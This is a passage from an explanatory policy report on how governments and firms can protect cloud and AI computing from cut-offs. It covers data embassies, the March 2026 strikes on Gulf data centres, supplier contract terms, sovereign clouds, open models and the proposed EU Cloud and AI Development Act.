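- Luxembourg may not censor or restrict the site's communications. If these fail in an emergency, the site gets the same priority as diplomatic missions.

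The agreement has no end date, and either country can leave by giving 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then return the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can tell who that is, for example because an invader has installed its own government, Luxembourg must protect the data as it protects its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears.

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it on November 9, 2022, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). Monaco wanted a site at least 150 kilometres from its own territory, partly because of the risk of natural disasters. The treaty, printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), also bars Luxembourg's officials from accessing the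 data remotely without consent.

| Term | Estonia, 2017 | Monaco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to end the agreement | 24 months | 12 months |
| Warning before the premises get a new owner or manager | None stated | Six months, except in urgent cases |
| Regular supervision | None stated | A joint commission that meets every year |
| Disputes | Negotiation, then three arbitrators | The joint commission, then three arbitrators |
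| If one country ignores the arbitrators | Nothing stated | The other may suspend all or part of the agreement |

These notice periods are far longer than the US government has usually given foreign buyers of AI chips. But the treaties bind only the host and guest countries. If Estonia's servers contained American chips, Luxembourg could not seize them, though the US government could still stop the manufacturer from supplying parts or updates. That would matter more for an AI data centre than for a backup of the land register.

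No public dispute has tested either agreement. Luxembourg has had no evident reason to withdraw, and Estonia has not had to run its government from abroad. Estonia and Luxembourg belong to the EU and NATO, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a data embassy would fare in a less friendly country.

Governments in the Gulf want to go further and offer foreign users computing power as well as storage. Since 2018, Bahrain has had a law that lets foreign states' laws apply to designated cloud data there. The UAE has made data embassy agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported in January that the Emirati company G42 was trying to interest other governments in digital embassies, and that Saudi Arabia had drafted a law but not enacted it.

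The Saudi draft describes three types of site, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). In a "private" hub, only the guest country's law would apply. In an "extended" hub, an operator would host work under the guest country's law, and in a "virtual" hub, a cloud company would do so for customers of a foreign state. If an agreement ended, the guest would have 120 days to retrieve its data, the business newsletter EnterpriseAM reported. That is probably enough time to copy a population register, but it is too short to build a replacement data centre, so a guest that depended on the computing power would need a second site before it signed.

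In a framework published in May 2026, the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain identify the related danger that a surge in the host's own demand could crowd out the guest. They recommend protections against this, written plans for moving out, and regular drills.

### The March 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres

On March 1, 2026, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain. The technology news site The Stack believed this was the first physical attack on a data centre belonging to one of the largest cloud companies. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because of its possible role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work.

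Amazon divides each cloud region into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) notes that all the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other. Having several zones protects customers against a fire or a power cut, but a war can reach the whole region. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that Amazon lost two of its three UAE zones at the same time and that one in Bahrain was impaired.

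More strikes followed until early April. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026) quotes Amazon's notice that restoring the UAE region would take several months. Amazon told customers to move what they could to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups. It suspended billing in the meantime, but this did not cover the cost of moving.

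Customers who were free to move recovered quickly. EnterpriseAM reported that the transport app Careem and the delivery company Talabat were running again while Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down. The newsletter's own website, also hosted in the damaged region, came back after staff moved it to another Amazon region and manually restored missing data from their office systems.

Localisation rules made it harder for banks, hospitals and public bodies to move data abroad, though the UAE gave its banks some relief. By March 10, the country's central bank had sent them short-term certificates allowing them to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). Start Magazine's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities* also describes the permission as temporary and limited to some cloud functions.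 Christian's claim that customers under such rules could not legally move their data abroad and had to endure the outage is therefore too sweeping for UAE banks. Semafor found no similar relaxation elsewhere in the Gulf.

The permission came after the damage, so a bank that had obeyed a strict rule against foreign copies might have had nothing outside the region to restore, while a bank that already had a copy in Frankfurt could switch to it. It is unclear how much of the banks' downtime the law caused, since their systems may also have been harder to move than a delivery app's.

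Local hosting reduces some political risks but concentrates physical ones. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is less exposed to European privacy rulings than one in Dublin, but much more exposed to Iranian drones. The Amazon customers in the UAE also still faced some political risk because their operator was American. A sovereign cloud with a local operator would avoid part of that risk, but it would be just as vulnerable to bombing if all its sites were in one small country.

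About a week before Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament lifted a legal restriction that had kept government data out of commercial clouds. Officials then copied important registers to data centres abroad during the fighting. Other governments could write such an exception in peacetime. They could approve a foreign cloud region, let banks and hospitals keep an encrypted copy of their data there with the keys at home, and allow them to switch to it as soon as the local service fails.

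## Contract and ownership designs compared

A bank that keeps a copy of its data abroad can use it in a crisis only if someone keeps the servers running. Some customers negotiate clauses that make it harder for a supplier to stop service. Others change who owns or operates the machines so that they depend less on the supplier. Clauses cost less, but they cannot make it lawful for a supplier to disobey its own government. Changing the ownership protects the customer more, although the protection weakens as software ages and parts fail.

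### Standard suspension terms

Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets the company close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice. Amazon can also do so immediately "in order to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". Because a request is enough, Amazon does not have to wait for a binding order that it could challenge. Customers have 30 days to retrieve their data after an ordinary closure, but the agreement does not promise this when Amazon closes an account for legal reasons, even though those customers probably had no time to prepare.

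Google Cloud's terms are somewhat more favorable to customers. If a customer breaks the acceptable-use policy, Google normally asks the customer to fix the problem and suspends service only if the problem remains after 24 hours. But Google can suspend a customer immediately when it reasonably believes the law requires it. It promises to lift the suspension once the cause has been resolved, and to explain the reason if the customer asks and the law allows.

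Access to a hosted model can end for more reasons than access to a rented server. Developers regularly retire old versions, and Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice. Terms for hosted models also often let the supplier end service if one of its own suppliers withdraws. A dispute between a model developer and a cloud company can therefore cut off a customer who has no contract with the cloud company.

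These terms leave the customer with little to claim. Amazon's agreement excuses failures caused by "acts or orders of government" and generally limits damages to the previous 12 months' fees. A supplier with similar terms would probably not breach its contract by obeying an order like the one of June 2026.

### Project Nimbus

Israel's government obtained much stronger terms in 2021, when it awarded Google and Amazon a cloud contract called Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion. Finance ministry officials said at the time that the companies could not shut down the service or refuse to serve particular government bodies. The contract is secret, but in October 2025 The Guardian and two partner publications, citing Israeli government documents, reported that it bars Google and Amazon from suspending service even if Israel's use breaks the companies' rules. According to their report, a company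 that suspended service would face financial penalties and a lawsuit.

Google has said instead that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which account is right, or whether Israel has its own version of those terms.

A large contractual penalty for ending service can discourage over-compliance. The supplier in the earlier example had $1 million of profit and faced a possible $40 million sanctions penalty. If it would owe the customer $15 million for leaving, instead of $3 million, it would stay until it put the chance of the sanctions penalty above (1 + 15) / 40 = 40%, instead of 10%. The larger sum might keep a nervous compliance department from acting on a rumour, but not from obeying a direct order from the US government, because disobeying would almost certainly bring a penalty.

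Employees and campaigners have pressed Google and Amazon to stop work on Nimbus, but neither company has announced a suspension. Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins at its offices in April 2024. Microsoft, which had bid for Nimbus and lost, disabled services for an Israeli military unit in September 2025 under its ordinary rules. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

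This contrast may not mean that the clause works, because no public evidence suggests that Google or Amazon ever wanted to suspend Israel's service but were deterred by the contract. The US government has not ordered them to suspend it, either. Few other customers could demand such a clause, since most spend far less and do not run a competition that the largest cloud companies are eager to win.

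### Microsoft's promise to go to court

In April 2025 Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available". It said it would make the promise binding by adding it to its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and the promise has been contractual since September 2025.

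Microsoft's announcement did not extend the contractual promise to companies, universities or city councils, and it did not mention international organisations such as the ICC. A French ministry could therefore sue Microsoft for failing to fight an order, while a private hospital in Lyon would have only the public pledge.

The wording also does not cover Microsoft's own decisions to close accounts. It might not cover an order against one sanctioned person or one AI model either, because it refers to orders to suspend "cloud operations in Europe". Most of the cut-offs since 2022 were of these narrower kinds.

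Even for a general suspension, Microsoft promises only to contest the order, with no guarantee that it will win or keep the service running in the meantime. Unless a judge temporarily blocked the order, Microsoft would probably have to obey it while the case continued. Microsoft could sue faster and with more lawyers than Legion LegalTech did over Fable 5, but a short suspension might still end before a ruling. Limits on judicial review of BIS's decisions would also make it harder for Microsoft to challenge an export control successfully.

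Microsoft said European partners would take over under contingency arrangements if a court required it to suspend services. It did not offer compensation for a lost service, though it had already promised to compensate customers if it disclosed their data in breach of EU law.

Microsoft also argued that its European data centres "aren't on wheels" and are subject to local law, and said that a board made up only of European nationals would oversee them. Local law and the board make it easier for European governments to influence Microsoft's local companies. But the buildings are the part of the service that Europe could most easily replace. The US company still develops the software, and the American government can order it to stop.

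### Backup code in Switzerland

To make a takeover possible, Microsoft said it would store copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give its European partners the legal right to use it if necessary. This is a form of escrow, which customers of small software companies have long used so that a third party will release the code to them if the developer goes bankrupt.

A partner with the code would still have to turn it into working programs, install them on thousands of servers and replace any login or payment systems that depended on the United States. Its engineers would then have to maintain software they did not write. Regular rehearsals could shorten this work, but a partner opening the repository for the first time during a crisis might need months. Customers would have no service during that time unless the existing system kept running.

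If Microsoft stopped updating the copy, it would also start to go out of date, and the partner would have to find and fix new security flaws itself. The announcement mentions Microsoft's code but not AI models. Many customers use Azure to reach models from other companies, such as OpenAI, and a partner could restore the cloud without having those models to run on it.

Storing the code in Switzerland makes it harder for the US government to seize, but American software generally remains subject to US export controls abroad. Granting the rights in advance protects a partner from a later refusal by Microsoft, but not from US penalties for using the software. Those penalties could matter to any European company with business in America.

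### Separately operated clouds

A separately operated cloud needs no sudden takeover, because a local company already runs it. Bleu, a joint venture between the French companies Capgemini and Orange, offers Microsoft's cloud and office software under French control. In Germany, SAP's subsidiary Delos is building a similar service for the public sector, with German staff and data centres.

Amazon has kept ownership of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026 under a German subsidiary. Staff in the EU run it, and Amazon says it can operate indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world. Some of those staff have access to a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it.

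If the US government ordered Microsoft to stop supplying Bleu and Delos, their servers could keep running, and staff could still create accounts, restart machines and restore backups. But the operators would stop receiving Microsoft's monthly security fixes, which attackers study to find flaws in systems that lack them. If someone discovered a serious flaw, an operator might have to disconnect some services from the internet within weeks. Otherwise, it might run safely for many months.

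The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, by contrast, is run by staff who know Amazon's software and have the code, so they are probably better able to repair it. But Amazon owns the German subsidiary that employs them and could replace its managers. The staff might have to choose between following their employer's instructions and honouring customers' contracts, and a European court might not resolve the conflict in time.

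All three clouds also need replacement chips and servers. A French or German operator has no special right to buy them, and the largest AI chips come mainly from American designers. A cut-off that included hardware would therefore gradually reduce the clouds' capacity, regardless of who employed the staff.

Two earlier cases are discouraging. In 1982, Dresser France lost access to its American parent's technical information. From 2016, Microsoft offered a German cloud in which T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data as a trustee. It had fewer features than Microsoft's ordinary cloud. Microsoft stopped taking new customers in 2018 and closed the service in October 2021. Customers had plenty of time to move, but the trustee could not keep the service going after Microsoft decided to end it.

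### Systems that run disconnected

Some customers install a cloud company's software on machines in their own building. If the software needs no outside connection, the supplier cannot switch it off remotely. Google sells a version of its cloud that works without a connection to Google or the internet and can run its Gemini models. Typical customers are armies and intelligence agencies, which isolate their systems to protect secrets as well as to keep control.

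A system on the customer's premises may still depend on its supplier. Microsoft's Azure Local normally has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it cannot, existing virtual machines keep running, but the customer cannot create new ones. Microsoft also offers a version designed for permanent disconnection. Before assuming that local machines are safe, a buyer should therefore ask what happens after 30 days without contact and when the licence expires.

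Disconnected systems can last longer without updates than clouds on the public internet because they are harder for attackers to reach. They still need staff, spare parts and, for AI, occasional new models. The supplier keeps the copyright and may encrypt the models so that the customer can run them but not copy them. If the supplier's government bans support, the customer still controls a working system, but it slowly becomes outdated.

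Nayara Energy's dispute with SAP is the best recent test of how installed business software holds up without support. The software kept working for nearly 14 months, although Nayara's lawyers said it soon lacked a tax update. A program can become less useful without developing a fault, because laws, prices and connected systems change.

### User-held chips and open models

In the most independent design, the user owns the chips and runs a downloaded open-weight model on them. The user has no account that the model's developer or a cloud company could close, and decides who may use the system and when to replace the model.

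Chinese data centres have tested the hardware side since October 2022 by running the chips they already had. How long such chips last depends on how hard the owner works them and how many spares it has. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 8% of the chips having a fault each year:

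- 200 / 16,384 = 1.2% in 54 days
- 1.2% × 365 / 54 = about 8% a year

Many such faults need only a restart. In the worst case, where every fault destroys a chip and the owner has no spares, a centre that began with 1,000 chips would have about 780 after three years and 660 after five. This gradual loss would give the owner time to decide which uses matter most.

Software support may end sooner. Nvidia supports a long-term version of its data-centre driver for three years. An isolated user can keep using an old driver, but a new model may need features that the driver lacks.

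Open models have the strongest written promise of the designs compared here. Some developers use the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants "perpetual" and "irrevocable" rights as long as the user follows its conditions. US export regulations generally do not cover software that anyone can download freely. Other developers impose restrictions. For example, Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 gives companies based in the EU no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Users would benefit from keeping a copy of the licence with the model files.

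A government could also try to control chips after delivery. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. A supplier could then refuse parts or service to an owner whose chips failed the location check, even if the check itself didn't switch them off.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

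The EU may soon require public bodies to consider these differences when they buy cloud services, under the Cloud and AI Development Act that the European Commission proposed on June 3, 2026. *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (European Commission, 2026) sets out four "assurance levels" with increasingly strict conditions for providers. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) reports the Commission's estimates of how many public contracts would fall under each level.

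| Level | Main conditions | Protection against a foreign "kill switch" | Share of public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, with servers and customer data there | None | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff also in the EU, and an independent audit | A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented foreign disruption and need not obey foreign sanctions | About 20% |
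| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens, and no foreign control of the provider | Foreign-controlled providers excluded, except from approved countries | Less than 10% |
| 4 | A higher security certificate, and no foreign control of the software's development | Foreign-controlled providers excluded without exception | About 1% |

Providers can assess themselves for level 1 but need an outside auditor for the other levels, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). Level 1 would cover public work such as tourism campaigns and general administration, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). An EU government's equivalent of GOV.UK Chat might well fall under level 1. If so, the law would keep its data in Europe but wouldn't protect the service from a cut-off.

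From level 2, the rules address the main weaknesses of separately operated clouds. Providers must block any remote feature in foreign companies' software that could seriously disrupt the service. They must also have outsiders check the source code of security-related parts, and plan how to move to other software if a foreign government restricts supply. The protection from foreign sanctions does not apply to sanctions that are legitimate under EU or national law, so a customer in Nayara's position would get no help against the EU's own measures.

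It is unclear whether an American-owned cloud could reach level 2. The proposal would require "legal, technical and organisational measures" that prevent disruption. An auditor might accept that a subsidiary with its own staff, network and code meets this test, but a stricter one could object that the American parent can still dismiss managers who refuse its instructions.

The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a US law that compels American companies to hand over data makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach", according to Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). But Irion and Warso argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that level 2 still leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the largest American companies. Which reading prevails would depend on the audits.

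Level 3 would normally exclude the AWS European Sovereign Cloud because Amazon owns it. Bleu and Delos have a better chance of qualifying because their owners are European. But auditors must also consider whether a foreign company influences a provider through commercial links, and both providers depend on Microsoft's software. They could hardly reach level 4 while Microsoft controls its development.

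None of the levels covers hardware, which the annexes expressly exclude. A provider could meet every condition of level 4 while running entirely on American chips that it could not replace without a US licence. This is a large omission for an AI service. Irion recommends extending the assessment to critical hardware and its suppliers.

Under the European Commission's proposal, the Commission could make an exception and allow providers from an approved foreign country to apply for level 3. The country would have to meet six conditions, including having no measures that could compel a provider to disrupt service and none that impede the supply of "state-of-the-art technologies". The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models suggests that the United States would struggle to meet either of these two conditions. If a country stopped qualifying, the Commission would have to amend, suspend or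 repeal its approval.

Public bodies could also buy a service without the required level in exceptional cases. They would have to show that no suitable recognised service existed, that a similar tender in the previous year had failed, or that complying would cost a disproportionate amount. The proposal does not define "disproportionate". A ministry that strongly preferred its existing American supplier might use this exception often.

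A customer could seek compensation from a provider that broke its duties under these rules, which is more than standard cloud terms usually offer. But the customer would have to prove that the provider had neglected its duties, and even a well-prepared provider might lose access to foreign software.

Member states would have a year after the law took effect to assess which public activities need levels 2 to 4. Public bodies that had to change service as a result could take up to another 12 months to move. If the law took effect in mid-2027, some bodies might not have moved until mid-2029. The law firm Covington expects uncertainty in the meantime and suggests on its Inside Global Tech blog that some authorities may delay moving to the cloud.

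Private companies would not have to follow these procurement rules, though those in critical sectors could make similar assessments. The Commission could later require some of them to do so.

The act was still a proposal in November 2026. Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported that the European Parliament presented a report on it on November 11. Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before the act can become law, and they may change any of the conditions described here.

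### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

Since September 12, 2025, the EU Data Act has given cloud customers a right to leave. A contract may require at most two months' notice. The supplier must then help the customer move within 30 days while keeping the service running. If the 30-day deadline is technically impossible to meet, the supplier must explain why and can take up to seven months. The customer then gets at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From January 12, 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching.

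Suppose a Belgian insurer gives two months' notice on March 1. The move should normally finish by the end of May, and the insurer can retrieve any remaining data until the end of June. If the supplier needs the full seven months, the move could last until the end of November. This timetable suits a customer who is worried about its supplier but still has service, so it would not have helped Fable 5's customers.

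The right to switch suppliers is also stronger for ordinary computing than for AI models. A supplier of basic processing and storage must take reasonable steps to help customers get equivalent results from the new supplier. A supplier of more complex services must mainly provide open interfaces and let customers export their data. A customer leaving a hosted model can take its own documents and records but has no right to a copy of the model.

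The European Commission accepts that the Data Act makes it easier to leave a supplier but does not create a European one to move to. Customers can still use the Act to prepare for a move. For example, an insurer that moves one small service this year will learn which parts depend on its current supplier, and can fix those before it needs to move its other services.

### Objections from suppliers and critics

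Suppliers object mainly that the proposed act excludes companies because of their nationality. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calls it discriminatory (Peters 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). Propp reports that technology associations from Japan, Canada and Australia, as well as the United States, have asked EU governments to revise it. Their complaint has some merit, because Japanese and Canadian companies would lose business over a risk that comes mainly from the US government. The exception for approved countries could help them if the Commission used it.

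The law firm William Fry argues in *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* that the level a provider can reach depends more on its corporate structure and home country than on its engineering. This is unwelcome for a company that has spent heavily on security, but better engineering would not have prevented most of the cut-offs of 2025 and 2026, which came from governments and compliance departments.

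European ownership does not remove foreign pressure. Propp notes that the French cloud company OVH has acknowledged complying with the American data-access law, and that Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data. European providers may also fear US sanctions, as ProcoliX did when it dropped the ICC.

Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Irion expects it to preserve the status quo because about 70% of public contracts would stay at level 1. Irion wants public bodies to use several suppliers by default, whereas under the proposal governments would only be asked to consider doing so. Using several suppliers would not protect them against an American order if all those suppliers depended on the United States.

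European telecoms companies take a position in between. Their association, Connect Europe (2026), supports common sovereignty criteria but wants them to be "ambitious but proportionate", along with more investment and less duplication between laws. Its members hope to sell cloud services themselves, so they have a reason to favour rules that exclude American rivals, but not rules that would be expensive for them to meet.

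Customers may also lose access to better services. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened with roughly 90 services, while Amazon offers more than 200 elsewhere. In 2023, France's data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run the country's Health Data Hub, a store of health records for research. Propp reports that France has since decided to move it to a French provider. The delay may have been reasonable because researchers needed a working system, but they depended on an American company until a domestic one was ready.

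A customer can limit this cost by protecting only its most important work. Suppose a hospital group uses the best hosted model for everything, and running an open model in its place would take 200 chips. At $3 an hour per chip, a complete backup would cost about $5.3 million a year (200 × 8,760 hours × $3). If the backup covered only emergency and prescription checks, and these needed 10 chips, it would cost about $263,000 a year. During a cut-off, staff could write letters and meeting notes themselves.

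The group would have to use the backup regularly to know that it worked. A weaker model might give unsafe answers to instructions written for a stronger one, and without testing, staff would discover this only when they had to rely on the backup. Testing it every month on a sample of real cases would add to the cost, but would make the backup far more valuable than a contract right that nobody had practised using.

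### Designs against the three shocks

Most current contract and ownership designs for AI computing have not been tested by the kind of shock they are meant to survive. The clearest successes come from installed equipment and older industries. In the table, a design "held" if the user kept the service or capacity it was supposed to protect, and "failed" if the user lost it, whether or not the supplier broke a contract.

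| Design | Export controls | Sanctions | Supplier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cloud or hosted-model terms | Tested and failed: Fable 5, June 2026 | Tested and failed: Nayara and Microsoft, July 2025 | Tested and failed: Anthropic's Chinese-owned customers, September 2025 |
| Ban on suspension | Untested | Untested | Untested: no known attempt to suspend Project Nimbus, despite protests |
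| Duty to contest orders in court | Untested | Untested | Untested: Microsoft's promise does not cover its own decisions |
| Priority for local law | Untested | Tested and held, provisionally: Nayara and SAP, September 2026 | Untested |
| Guaranteed quantity | Tested and held: US grain for the Soviet Union, 1980 | Untested | Untested |
| Indefeasible right of use | Untested | Untested | Tested and held when the network changed owners: WorldCom, 2006 |
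| Public service agreement | Untested | Untested | Tested and held through bankruptcy and a takeover: Intelsat, 2020–2025 |
| Data embassy | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Backup code with usage rights | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Separately operated cloud | Untested for AI; a similar arrangement failed at Dresser France, 1982 | Untested | Tested and failed: Microsoft's German cloud, closed in 2021 |
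| Installed or disconnected system | Untested for AI | Tested and held without updates: Nayara's SAP software, 2025–2026 | Untested |
| User-owned chips | Tested and held for existing capacity: Chinese data centres since 2022 | Untested | Untested |
| Downloaded open model | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| EU switching rights | Untested in a sudden cut-off | Untested in a sudden cut-off | Untested in a sudden cut-off |
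| EU assurance levels 2 to 4 | Untested: not yet law | Untested: not yet law | Untested: not yet law |
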